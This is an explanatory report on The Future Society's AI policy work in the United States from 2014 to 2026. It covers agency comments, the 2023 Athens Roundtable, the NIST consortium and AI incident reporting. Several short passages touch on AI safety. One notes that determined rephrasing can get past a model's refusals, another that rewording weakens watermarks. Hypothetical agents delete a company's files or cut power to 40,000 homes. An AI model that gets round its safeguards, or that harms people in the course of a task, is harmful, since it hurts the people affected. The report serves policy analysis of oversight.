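# The Future Society's AI policy work in the United States

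## The organisation and its comments to federal agencies, 2014 to mid-2023

The Future Society (TFS) is a nonprofit that advises governments and international bodies on how to govern artificial intelligence. It began in 2014 as an incubator at the Harvard Kennedy School and later became independent, according to the profile *The Future Society* on InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks US advocacy groups. Much of its work has been outside the United States. The TFS staff profile *Niki Iliadis* lists past projects including help with the national AI policy that Rwanda's cabinet approved in April 2023, and the Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference whose fourth edition met in the European Parliament. TFS has done less work in the United States, and the main written record of that work up to mid-2023 is three comments to federal agencies. It later held an edition of the Roundtable in Washington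 and joined a government-run research consortium.

Idealist's *The Future Society*, an entry on a nonprofit jobs site, lists TFS as a 501(c)(3), the US tax code's category for charities. That status exempts it from income tax and caps what it may spend on lobbying for or against legislation. Comments to executive agencies do not count towards the cap, so they are a natural way for a small charity to try to influence policy. The Idealist entry places TFS in Boston. Iliadis, who leads its international governance work and oversees the Roundtable, works from Los Angeles. The Future Society's *Press Room* describes the organisation as "based in the US and Europe" and mentions no Washington office.

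The Future Society's interests narrowed over the decade. Earlier US entries in the index of posts on its website include data forums in Washington and California and a policy seminar for state legislators. In Impactpool's *TFS*, another recruitment profile, the organisation gives its focus "as of 2023" as the research and development of advanced AI systems. Its two comments from that year closely fit this description.

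### What a comment can do, and to whom

A request for comment, or request for information, is a notice in which a federal agency asks the public questions. The agency publishes the notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and sets a deadline by which anyone may reply. Agencies follow a similar procedure when they propose binding regulations, but then they must answer the significant comments, or a court may strike the regulation down. An agency that only asks for views does not have to respond. All three TFS comments answered requests of this kind.

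The powers of the agency on the receiving end matter just as much. Four come up in TFS's US work:

- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in the White House, instructs other federal agencies. Its memoranda can tell a department how to go about regulating, but they place no duties on companies.
- The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in the Commerce Department, advises the president. It collects evidence and writes reports.
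- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), also in the White House, advises the president on science and coordinates strategy across agencies.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), again in Commerce, develops technical standards, evaluations and practice guides, as *United States AI for all policy*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, explains. Companies follow them by choice unless some other law or contract makes them compulsory.

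So none of the four could have ordered an AI developer to submit to an audit. The most TFS could hope for was a recommendation that Congress or a regulator might later act on or, from OMB, an instruction that changed how regulators behave.

### The 2020 joint comment to OMB

In January 2020, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published the first request, *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020), which invited views on a draft titled "Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications". President Trump's Executive Order 13859 of 2019 had called for the guidance. The comment period ran from 13 January to 13 March.

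The draft covered how agencies should regulate, or refrain from regulating, the AI systems that companies build and sell. Agencies were to weigh costs against benefits and avoid rules that would needlessly hold back innovation. The draft did not cover the government's own use of AI, which OMB addressed in memoranda of 2024 and 2025. In recent articles, "OMB's AI guidance" probably refers to those memoranda.

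The Future Society's index of posts lists a joint comment on the draft, but gives only its title, not the co-signers or what they asked for. The entry is evidence of little more than TFS taking part in American debates over AI regulation by 2020.

Other organisations also commented on the guidance. In *Comments regarding "Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications"* (2020), the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argued for "soft law", meaning guidance and standards without legal force. In *200313 Comments AI Regulatory Guidance OMB* (2020), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, praised the administration's leadership on AI. OMB issued the final memorandum in November 2020 and kept its preference for light regulation. It is unclear from the title of their comments alone whether TFS and its partners had wanted something stricter.

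### The 2023 response to NTIA

In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's public release, NTIA opened an inquiry into AI accountability. NTIA (2023) asked what regulatory or self-regulatory measures could give outsiders reliable evidence, which it called assurance, that an AI system is "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". It asked 34 questions and promised to use the answers in a report.

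TFS's reply centred on general-purpose AI systems (GPAIS), its term for systems that can do many different tasks. According to TFS's own short summary, the response stressed scrutiny of how developers design and build these systems. It encouraged third-party assessments and audits, as well as "contestability tools" that let affected people challenge unfavourable AI-assisted decisions. It also encouraged a "horizontal" approach to regulation, in which rules apply across all sectors rather than to a single field such as banking or medicine.

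The summary lists these requests without explaining them, but the emphasis on design and development suggests a rationale.

A software firm might build a tool that ranks job applicants using another developer's large language model. New York City has a rule specifically for this use, which allows employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias. The main part of the check compares the rates at which the tool selects different groups. If the tool passes 200 of 500 men (40%) and 150 of 500 women (30%), the auditor divides the lower rate by the higher and reports an impact ratio of 0.75. This is below the four-fifths mark that US employment regulators have long treated as a warning sign.

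That is a useful test of the hiring tool, and it tells nobody very much about the model underneath. An auditor who examined the model before release would ask different things:

- Can it give competent help with writing malware or making a dangerous pathogen, and do its safeguards hold when a determined user tries to get round them?
- Does it reproduce private information from its training data?
- Could an outsider steal the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that lets anyone run a copy?
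- Has the developer told the firms downstream what the model does badly, so that the hiring company knows what to test for?

None of these would show up in an impact ratio, and only the developer can fix several of them. The hiring firm can change its own instructions to the model or drop the product, but it cannot remove private data from the developer's training set. The same fault would also be present in the tutoring app, the medical note-taker and every other product built on that model, including products in fields with no rule.

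The example also shows the limits of an upstream audit. Auditors working before release cannot know which applicants will apply, what cut-off score an employer will choose, or how the software firm will word its instructions. A model could pass every item on the list and still be central to a discriminatory hiring process. TFS's request for contestability makes most sense once the model is in use, when somebody has already lost a job or a loan. The single-use rule and the upstream audit catch different failures, so the serious disagreement is over whether the upstream audit should exist as well, and whether the law should require it.

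### What NTIA recommended

NTIA received more than 1,440 comments before publishing its report on 27 March 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). The most prominent recommendation was for audits. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) quoted Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, telling reporters that the government "ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems", such as those that directly affect physical safety or health. He compared these audits to the financial audits of public companies. Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024) listed other recommendations, including "nutrition labels" that describe a system's training data and limitations, a review of liability rules, and registries of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits.

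Set beside TFS's four requests, the result looks like this:

| TFS's request | NTIA's position in 2024 | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny of the design and development of GPAIS | Accountability across the whole AI lifecycle and value chain, with demands that rise with risk | Close, though NTIA wrote about AI systems in general |
| Third-party assessments and audits | Independent evaluations, compulsory for the highest-risk systems | Close on who should audit; TFS's summary does not say whether audits should be compulsory |
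| Tools for affected people to contest decisions | A review of who should be liable for harm | Loose: liability settles who pays afterwards |
| Horizontal rules for GPAIS | Sector-specific accountability, backed by "cross-sectoral horizontal capacity" | About halfway |

The main difference between NTIA and TFS is in the last row. NTIA left oversight with the individual sectors and proposed a shared federal capacity to support them. One reason, Davidson said in the same press call, was that high risk looks different from one sector to the next. TFS held that general-purpose systems needed their own rules, whatever the sector.

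A later NTIA report, on foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses), came somewhat closer. NTIA advised the government to standardise testing and auditing methods for these models, and to require independent or government audits "where appropriate and where authority exists". The second condition limited this advice considerably, because in 2024 no agency had clear authority to require audits of most general-purpose models, and NTIA could not create that authority.

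It would probably be hard to show that TFS caused much of the overlap, because so many others asked for the same things. In *Response to the NTIA's Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, written for the research institute Data & Society, Oduro, Singh and Metcalf (2023) called for compulsory impact assessments, public documentation and means of redress, which goes further than TFS's "tools". *Recommendations to NTIA on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023), from a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, started from the responsibility of developers and proposed measures based on evaluation, access and disclosure.

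BBB National Programs, which runs industry self-regulation schemes, analysed the comments in *Spilling the Tea on AI Accountability* and found broad agreement that audits are useful. Commenters disagreed over whether the law should require them and whether auditors had to come from outside the company. NTIA favoured compulsory, independent audits for the riskiest systems. TFS had also asked for outside auditors, though in its summary it only encouraged audits and left open whether the law should require them. Its comment may have added some weight to the case for independence, but NTIA's report drew on 1,440 submissions and would very likely have been the same without it.

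### The 2023 response to OSTP

The OSTP request overlapped with NTIA's but was far broader. In May 2023 the White House announced that it was preparing a National AI Strategy, and OSTP's *Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) invited suggestions by 7 July. The topics included civil rights, national security, economic growth and public services.

TFS's three proposed priorities for OSTP, again with general-purpose systems in mind, were security standards, frameworks for measurement and evaluation, and a code of conduct for the whole industry that develops GPAIS. Its summary gives no further detail, but the list fits well with the NTIA response, as Davidson's analogy with financial audits helps to show. An accountant can certify a company's books because the profession has agreed accounting principles to check them against. In mid-2023 nothing comparable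 existed for general-purpose AI, so two competent auditors could have tested the same model with different methods and reached opposite verdicts. In effect, TFS was asking OSTP for the measurement frameworks that its proposed audits needed to produce meaningful results.

Security standards address the concern about stolen weights in the example above, because a developer's safeguards offer little protection once somebody else can run the model without them. The code of conduct differs from the rest because a code normally binds only those who sign it. It could have served as a stopgap until legislation was in place, or as a first draft of that legislation.

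It is hard to link any outcome to the request because the promised strategy was never published. In November 2023 the German Marshall Fund (2023), a transatlantic policy organisation, still described the responses as input to a strategy in development, but the Biden administration left office in January 2025 without releasing one under that name.

Some of what TFS wanted appeared in other initiatives. On 21 July 2023, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included outside testing before release and protection of model weights. This was only two weeks after the OSTP deadline, so it is unlikely that any OSTP comment shaped them. In October the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Future Society says it contributed to that code, so an international forum may have been its better route on this item. President Biden's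 executive order on AI, issued the same month, gave NIST a large programme of work on evaluation, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### One set of rules, or one for each sector

Horizontal rules were disputed in both 2023 consultations, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was their clearest opponent. In its comment to NTIA, the Chamber called for flexible governance developed through a "transparent, voluntary, risk-based, and multi-stakeholder process" and objected to the "enormous scope" of NTIA's request (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023). A month later, in its *C_TEC Response and Feedback to the Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023), it agreed with OSTP that AI innovation was accelerating rapidly, which TFS would hardly have disputed. Such rapid change is a reason to avoid fixed rules that will soon be out of date, but it is equally a reason not to wait for each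 sector regulator to notice the same problem separately.

The Chamber's position rests on a respectable argument that an AI model's risk depends on its use. The same model is close to harmless when it drafts advertising copy and possibly dangerous when it advises on drug doses. A medicines regulator already knows what a dosing error does to a patient, which a general AI regulator would have to learn. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a market-minded research centre, added in its *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* that NTIA had paid too little attention in its request to the accountability society already has. Employment law, for instance, forbids discrimination whether a person or a program screens the applicants. The Center said the agency could lay the ground for effective government action by acknowledging this existing accountability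 and identifying any lasting market failures.

This objection seems right for the hiring tool, but it is much weaker for the general-purpose model underneath it. No sector regulator is responsible for checking whether such a model can help with a cyberattack, because that ability belongs to no sector, and existing liability law mostly applies after the damage is done. The Chamber's approach deals with most of the problem if the most serious harms come from particular uses, but sector rules leave developers to decide how to handle any that come from abilities a model has in every use.

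A second, related disagreement, which may be bigger than the first, is about whether rules should be mandatory or voluntary. NIST's risk management framework, a general guide to handling the risks of AI, is already horizontal, meaning that it applies across sectors, and BBB National Programs found that all groups of commenters wanted future regulation to build on it. Businesses could accept a framework for every sector but resisted making it mandatory. In its summary, TFS "encourages" audits but does not explicitly say they should be compulsory, so it is certain that TFS and the Chamber disagree about regulating GPAIS, but less certain that they disagree about audits.

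Other critics shared TFS's worry about powerful systems but thought "general-purpose" was the wrong place to draw the boundary. In its *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank on the political right, accepted external safety audits and even licensing, but only for the most powerful systems, "especially ones that are yet to be developed". It asked NTIA to separate narrow AI from generally intelligent systems in its definitions.

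The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began at Oxford, took a similar view in its submission to OSTP. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues argued in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence (Response to the OSTP Request for Information)* that foundation models already cause significant harm and that more extreme risks might emerge as the models become more capable. They called for specific regulation of "frontier" models, the most capable foundation models, and for regulators to know more about how companies develop them.

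GovAI and TFS both want oversight to apply to developers before a model has any particular use, but they differ over which developers it should cover. A small chatbot model that a university lab trains on a modest budget can do many tasks, so it is a GPAIS in TFS's sense, but it is far from the frontier. Under GovAI's approach the lab would carry no special burden. Under a horizontal regime for all GPAIS it might face the same audit as the largest companies, unless the rules scaled with risk, which TFS's summary does not address. GovAI conceded that the scope of frontier regulation is hard to define. A threshold based on computing power or test scores needs constant revision as methods improve, and a developer can aim to stay just below it. Breadth of use is easier to recognise and changes more slowly, but a rule based on it would cover many systems that raise little concern.

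## The Athens Roundtable in Washington, November and December 2023

The Future Society held its yearly conference in Washington less than five months after the OSTP deadline. The fifth Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law met at George Washington University on 30 November and 1 December 2023. It covered foundation models and generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. A conference has even less formal weight than a comment, since no agency has to file or read the proceedings. But it can attract people who might not read a comment to NTIA, and the featured speakers included five members of Congress.

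### Why Washington, and why then

The Future Society (TFS) explained the timing of the Roundtable in a press release of 13 November, *The Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington* (2023). That year, Congress had held hearings, lawmakers had introduced bills, AI companies had made voluntary commitments and President Biden had issued an executive order. Abroad, Britain had just hosted the first AI Safety Summit, China had introduced rules for generative AI, and the EU was close to finishing its AI Act. TFS wanted governments to act on these "policy windows".

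The Roundtable has no permanent location. The 2022 edition met in the European Parliament while its members were still working on the AI Act, and The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) describes a seventh edition in London with 140 participants. Washington was an obvious choice for 2023 because Congress and the White House had both recently become busy with AI.

George Washington University's event page, *Athens Roundtable* (2023), links the theme to worries about the growing power of big technology companies, threats to the "democratic order", and regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the firms it oversees.

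### Executive Order 14110

Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, exactly a month before the Roundtable opened. A president can instruct federal agencies this way, but can place duties on companies only under a power that Congress has already granted. Most of the order was therefore a long list of jobs for departments, many of them with deadlines. NIST had some of the biggest. By late July 2024, 270 days after the signing, it had to:

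- write a companion to its AI risk management framework for generative AI, and another to its guide on secure software development
- start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do, especially where they could cause harm through cyberattacks or biology
- set guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave
- help provide testbeds where developers could run such tests.

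The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require reports from companies. Developers of "dual-use foundation models" had to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red-teaming. The order defined these models partly by the serious risks they could pose to security, the economy or public health. Those risks are hard to establish before training, so the order also set an interim threshold of 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40% of that speed.

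The order matched some of what TFS had asked for that summer. NIST's work on evaluation closely matched the measurement frameworks in the OSTP response. But the order had developers report on their own red-teaming and did not require an outside auditor. Its computing threshold covered only frontier models, as GovAI preferred, while TFS had wanted rules for all general-purpose systems. NIST published the generative AI companion on schedule in July 2024, six months before President Trump revoked the order.

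### Hosts, money and format

TFS organised the Roundtable with eleven co-hosts. Two were research institutes, the university's Institute for International Science and Technology Policy (IISTP) and the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which the university helps run. The others were UNESCO, the OECD, the World Bank, the engineers' association IEEE, two advocacy groups (Homo Digitalis and the Center for AI and Digital Policy), the law firms Paul, Weiss and Arnold & Porter, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The Greek embassy was the event's patron, as the Greek presidency had been when the Roundtable began in 2019.

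It is less clear who paid. *Athens Roundtable on AI and Rule of Law Spotlights Ethical, Legislative Issues* (2023), an article on the university's news site, GW Today, calls TFS a sponsor and the other bodies "co-sponsors" but gives no amounts. None of the named co-sponsors sells AI models, which is mildly reassuring given the stated worry about capture, though Google was among the companies with speakers. One of the hosts, TRAILS, is a $20 million institute funded by NIST and the National Science Foundation, but this funding does not amount to an endorsement by NIST.

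Each of the two days ran from 10:00 to 15:30, according to George Washington University's *GW Hosts The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2023). Attendance was free. The auditorium had a waiting list, but online places were unlimited. The Elliott School of International Affairs' *IISTP Co-Hosts the Fifth Edition of the Athens Roundtable* (2023) links to recordings of both days.

### What the members of Congress argued

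TFS had announced two members of Congress as speakers, Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Yvette Clarke. By the time of the event, the speaker list also included Senators Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and Representative Sara Jacobs. GW Today names all five as featured speakers but quotes only the senators.

Schatz asked for "basic, common sense, future-proof principles" that would let companies innovate while protecting consumers. He had introduced bills to label AI-generated content and to have a federal commission work out a structure for regulating AI. GW Today compares the second bill to the Communications Act of the 1930s and the Communications Decency Act of the 1990s. These precedents are very different, since the 1934 act created a regulator that could grant or refuse broadcasting licences, while the main part of the 1996 act still in force shields internet platforms from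 liability for what their users post. A commission could have recommended a structure like either one.

The labelling bill also raises the technical problem of how to tell that unlabelled content came from an AI. TRAILS's *Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable* announced the computer scientist Tom Goldstein as a speaker. He and his colleagues had published a partial solution earlier that year, a watermark added as a model writes. The software uses a secret rule to mark about half the possible next words as "green" and nudges the model towards them. Ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, and the odds of finding 140 by chance are less than one in ten million. But heavy rewording weakens the watermark, and a developer who never adds it leaves nothing to detect, so a labelling law would work best on companies already willing to comply.

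Klobuchar wanted something much narrower. With Republicans Susan Collins and Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Coons, she had proposed a ban on deceptive AI-generated content meant to influence federal elections. She told the audience, "We can't sit on the sidelines while AI continues to advance."

Blumenthal said that with social media, Congress could have protected privacy and stopped companies from amassing power, but "Congress failed", and "gigantic monopolies" were the result. In September he and Hawley had published a framework that would require developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body.

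The senators agreed that Congress should act, and might well have voted for one another's bills, but each had a different idea of what regulation is for. Klobuchar's ban applied to one use of AI, while Schatz's labels applied to a kind of output, regardless of who made it or why. Blumenthal's licences applied to developers before any particular use. That makes his plan the closest of the three to what TFS had asked NTIA for, and considerably stricter than "encouraging" audits.

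Clarke's legislation was also close to TFS's position. She sponsored the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require companies to assess the effects of automated systems that make important decisions about people, for instance about jobs or loans.

The lawmakers stressed the need for bipartisan cooperation, yet all five were Democrats. Hawley and Collins, the Republican partners on these bills, were not among the featured members. Keith Sonderling, a Republican member of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, was on the announced programme and later became deputy labour secretary under Trump. The lack of Republican lawmakers probably mattered more later than at the time, because Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress from January 2025.

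### Bengio, Marcus and Tabassi

The programme also listed Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and Elham Tabassi. The university's report on the event does not cover their remarks, but their views at the time are easy to find in other sources.

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, had told a Senate subcommittee in July that human-level AI might be only years or a couple of decades away, and that people could lose control of it. He asked for regulation, liability for developers and far more public research on safety. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubted that large language models would lead to general intelligence. He worried more about what unreliable systems were already doing, such as producing convincing falsehoods in bulk. In May he had told the same subcommittee that AI needed a safety review before wide release, somewhat like the review of new medicines.

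Marcus and Bengio both wanted checks before release, so their disagreement affects what a check should look for more than whether to regulate. An auditor following Marcus would measure false statements and harm to users, while one following Bengio would put more effort into dangerous abilities that no customer has asked for and would want the checks to start during training. TFS's emphasis on design and development fits Bengio's concerns slightly better, though its request for ways to contest decisions fits Marcus's.

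Tabassi, by contrast, had work to do under the executive order. She had led NIST's work on its AI risk management framework, which the agency now had to extend to generative AI.

### The eight recommendations

After the event, TFS published *Towards Effective Governance of Foundation Models and Generative AI*, with highlights and eight key recommendations that TFS says "emerged from discussions". The TFS index of posts gives the number of recommendations but not their content.

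The eight recommendations are best treated as TFS's own, made after listening to its guests. That they "emerged from discussions" does not mean the participants agreed to them. Accounts of the two days describe panels and conversations, with no vote or joint declaration, and do not show that Schatz or Bengio supported all eight. TFS also did much to shape what people discussed. IISTP's *The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2023), an invitation from before the event, already set out the aims of international coordination and a "comprehensive approach" to governing these models through safety assessments, security measures and regulation "from development to deployment". Homo Digitalis (2023) also advertised measurement and evaluation as a theme. Security and evaluation had been two of TFS's three priorities for OSTP that summer.

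An earlier text associated with the Roundtable, a manifesto on enforcing the law in the age of AI, has a clearer origin. The Future Society attributes it to a working group that met for a second year to draft it.

The aims and the lawmakers' proposals are specific enough to compare with what the United States did next:

| Proposal | Who would act, and how | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content (Schatz) | Congress, by requiring disclosure | The bill lapsed in January 2025 |
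| Ban on deceptive AI content in federal elections (Klobuchar) | Congress, through election law | A Senate committee approved it in May 2024; it lapsed in January 2025 |
| Licences for advanced general-purpose models (Blumenthal) | A new oversight body | No licensing law by late 2026 |
| Safety assessments from development to deployment (stated aim) | Developers, with methods from NIST | NIST guidance from 2024, which companies may ignore |
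| International coordination (stated aim) | Governments, by agreement | The US helped launch a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024 |

The government made progress on voluntary and technical measures but hardly any on binding ones. The main exception is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which Klobuchar sponsored with Republican Ted Cruz. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It restricts deepfakes, but it covers only one harm in one kind of content and does not regulate the developers of general-purpose models.

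The pattern of 2023 largely continued for those developers. A new AI accord in autumn 2026 again relied on voluntary self-regulation by the industry. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

### What such a meeting can change

It is hard to credit the Roundtable with much of this, mostly because of the timing. Biden had already signed the executive order. Klobuchar's bill and Blumenthal's framework both dated from September, so the senators had settled their positions before they attended. Blumenthal did not need TFS to introduce him to Bengio and Marcus, who had both testified before the subcommittee he chaired.

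The House members are a slightly better test of the Roundtable's influence, because Clarke and Jacobs both joined a bipartisan House task force on AI in February 2024. In its December 2024 report, the task force endorsed regulation by sector and an incremental approach, nearly the opposite of the horizontal rules TFS wanted. Two members out of 24 could not have decided the outcome, but if the Roundtable won them over to TFS's view, it had no visible effect on the report.

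Earlier editions produced some results that are easier to count. According to The Athens Roundtable's 2022 programme, its working groups had created an online course on AI and the rule of law and a continuing project on AI benchmarks. More than 4,400 people from over 140 countries registered for the course's pilot, though it did not change any American law.

The best opportunity to influence policy in Washington was probably at NIST, because the order had assigned it tasks but left many of the details undecided. On 21 December, three weeks after the Roundtable, NIST asked the public how it should carry them out, with replies due by 2 February 2024. Roundtable attendees could submit their ideas about red-teaming to the people drafting the guidelines. In February, Tabassi became chief technology officer of NIST's new AI Safety Institute, whose consortium TFS joined.

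## The NIST consortium and work on AI incidents, 2024 to 2026

NIST began recruiting for its AI consortium on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed the executive order that gave the agency a lot of evaluation work. In its call for members, NIST (2023) asked for expertise, models, data, products, infrastructure, or space for researchers and workshops. Most of the expertise it wanted was technical, but the list also included "responsible AI", "socio-technical methodologies" and economic analysis, so a policy nonprofit with no models or laboratory could apply.

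Each applicant sent a letter of interest describing what it could offer. NIST signed a cooperative research and development agreement with each applicant it accepted. Under such a contract, a federal laboratory and an outside partner pool staff, facilities and results. The law does not let the laboratory pay its partner, so membership brings The Future Society (TFS) no federal money. NIST received more than 600 letters by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023).

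### When TFS joined

The consortium launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members. TFS was not on the inaugural member list that NIST published that month, but it is on the current list, which NIST updated on 20 October 2026, so it joined after the launch.

The current list gives no joining dates. NIST stopped taking letters in early 2024 and called for new members in May 2026, so TFS probably either applied in the first round and was admitted late, or applied in 2026. Many other first-round applicants were admitted late, and the consortium had more than 290 members by December 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*.

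NIST picks consortium members for what they can contribute and does not endorse them or their policies, so membership is weak evidence of what it thinks of TFS. Other members include the tractor maker Deere, the New York Public Library, Palantir and Queer in AI. TFS has no documented contribution to the consortium. The membership list does not record what each member has done, and TFS does not mention the consortium in its description of its US programme.

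### The dispute over measuring safety

The first working groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. Before the groups started, leaders of the House science committee from both parties questioned whether AI safety research was ready in a December 2023 letter to NIST. They complained that researchers in the field often cited one another, faced too little criticism from outside experts and disagreed about basic definitions. They wanted NIST to hold any research it funded to normal scientific standards. Data & Society, which took up the objection, was one of the consortium's first members but is not on the October 2026 list.

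For example, suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests. That figure depends on who wrote the requests and how hard the testers tried. Another team that spent a week rephrasing the same requests might get the model to answer all of them. Unless the two teams agree on a method, the figure means very little, and a regulator could not sensibly base a rule on it.

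NIST did not really dispute this, and the weakness of the science was the reason for having a consortium. Elham Tabassi had said in the November call for members that the institute's research would "strengthen the scientific underpinnings of AI measurement". At the launch, NIST promised the foundations of "a new measurement science in AI safety".

Sharing methods among 200 organisations is a good answer to the complaint that the field is immature, but it does less for quality control, because it is not independent review and some of the organisations sell the models being tested. In 2023, TFS took NIST's side of this argument when it asked OSTP for measurement and evaluation frameworks.

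### New names and a new remit

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but the institute and its consortium remained in place. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The consortium's name also lost the word "safety". In reporting that change, MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted that CAISI still evaluates frontier models.

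That second change came on 29 May 2026. The AI Safety Institute Consortium became the NIST AI Consortium, and NIST said it would concentrate on "AI measurement, innovation and adoption", including the promotion of American AI technology. It has six task groups:

- one writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing AI systems, which then go to private standards bodies
- one develops tools for assessing AI risks and impacts
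- one looks for gaps in the methods of AI evaluation
- one works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, on misinformation, data leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models
- one designs templates for documenting datasets, models and tests
- one, which NIST is restarting from the old consortium, covers chemical and biological security.

Much of this would have fitted the old remit, so the measurement frameworks TFS asked for in 2023 have fared better under Trump than the executive order did. Nobody is required to use what the task groups produce, however.

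Existing members did not have to reapply in 2026, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. The October list has about 190 names, roughly 100 fewer than the consortium had in December 2024. Some organisations probably never signed. If TFS was already a member, its place on the shorter list suggests that it signed the amendment.

### Comments to NIST and the White House

TFS has fewer written comments on record after 2023. It does not appear on NIST's lists of commenters for the early 2024 request for comments on carrying out the executive order, or for the generative AI profile, the companion to the agency's risk management framework.

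In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Government Technology reported that the replies generally favoured putting risk management and human rights first. It is unclear whether TFS sent a reply.

It is also unclear whether TFS responded to NIST's 2026 request for comment on securing AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending emails or running code. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a roundup for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive comments. TFS is not among the commenters they list, but they listed only the comments they found noteworthy, so it may still have filed one.

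The agents docket shows why an "AI incident" is hard to define. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the government's existing definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that causes harm while acting with permission. For example, an agent that deletes a company's files by mistake may have used only the access its owner gave it, so a security team looking for a break-in would find nothing. In the same docket, Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for a shared database of AI vulnerabilities, like the existing public catalogue of software flaws.

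### The proposal for a federal database

TFS has been much more visible on incidents than in NIST's dockets. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported TFS's main public proposal to Washington, a national database, but named no bill in Congress. Other groups, including the Center for Data Innovation and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, had also supported the idea.

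Caroline Jeanmarie, TFS's director of US AI governance, proposed two levels of reporting. Companies would have to report the most serious events, including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They could report near misses and operational failures voluntarily. Jeanmarie argued that companies could then learn from one another's failures and the government would no longer have to find out about them from the news.

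Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that sweeping requirements would burden developers and produce information of little use. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. This is fairly close to TFS's compulsory level, and the two sides could perhaps agree on a short list of events.

Thierer's point about lawsuits is harder to settle. If a report can be used as evidence against the company that filed it, companies have a reason to say as little as possible. Jeanmarie replied that reporting lowers the legal risk, because a company that took part in monitoring and fixed its faults can show that it acted reasonably.

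This works for a company that fixed its faults. But if a company reported a near miss in March, did nothing and caused a death in June, its report would show that it knew of the danger. Perhaps it should be liable, but its lawyers will see that risk in March, and the company might not report at all. Aviation deals with this partly through confidentiality. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cited that system as a model almost a year before the Bloomberg story. TFS's voluntary level would probably need similar protection to attract many reports.

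Others had asked for a database before TFS, as ARI's memo shows. The Federation of American Scientists had urged Congress to set up a reporting system, arguing that the existing public collections were better suited to public accountability than to government use. A Senate bill introduced in 2024 would have had NIST update its National Vulnerability Database as part of a voluntary scheme for tracking AI security and safety incidents.

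The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) is a House bill from June 2026. According to the House Science Committee's summary, which does not mention TFS, it would have NIST set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities and failures, with common definitions and a national database. The bill includes the database from TFS's proposal but not the compulsory reporting, which is the more contested half.

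### One incident, step by step

TFS set out its wider views on incidents in *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which draws on a closed session with 36 experts from 12 countries at the London Roundtable in December 2025. The recommendations had notable support among the participants, but TFS says they are not a consensus.

A hypothetical case shows what they would change. An electric utility in Ohio schedules maintenance with an AI agent bought from a software firm. The agent runs on another company's general-purpose model. After that company updates the model, the agent takes the wrong line out of service, and 40,000 homes lose power for six hours, though nobody is hurt.

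Some definitions of an AI incident cover only actual damage, while others include near misses. The outage qualifies under both. If an engineer had spotted the mistake and cancelled the order, the event would have qualified only under the broader definitions, even though the fault in the model would have been the same. TFS wants broad definitions, with duties that increase with an event's severity, which would cover the near miss without treating it like a disaster.

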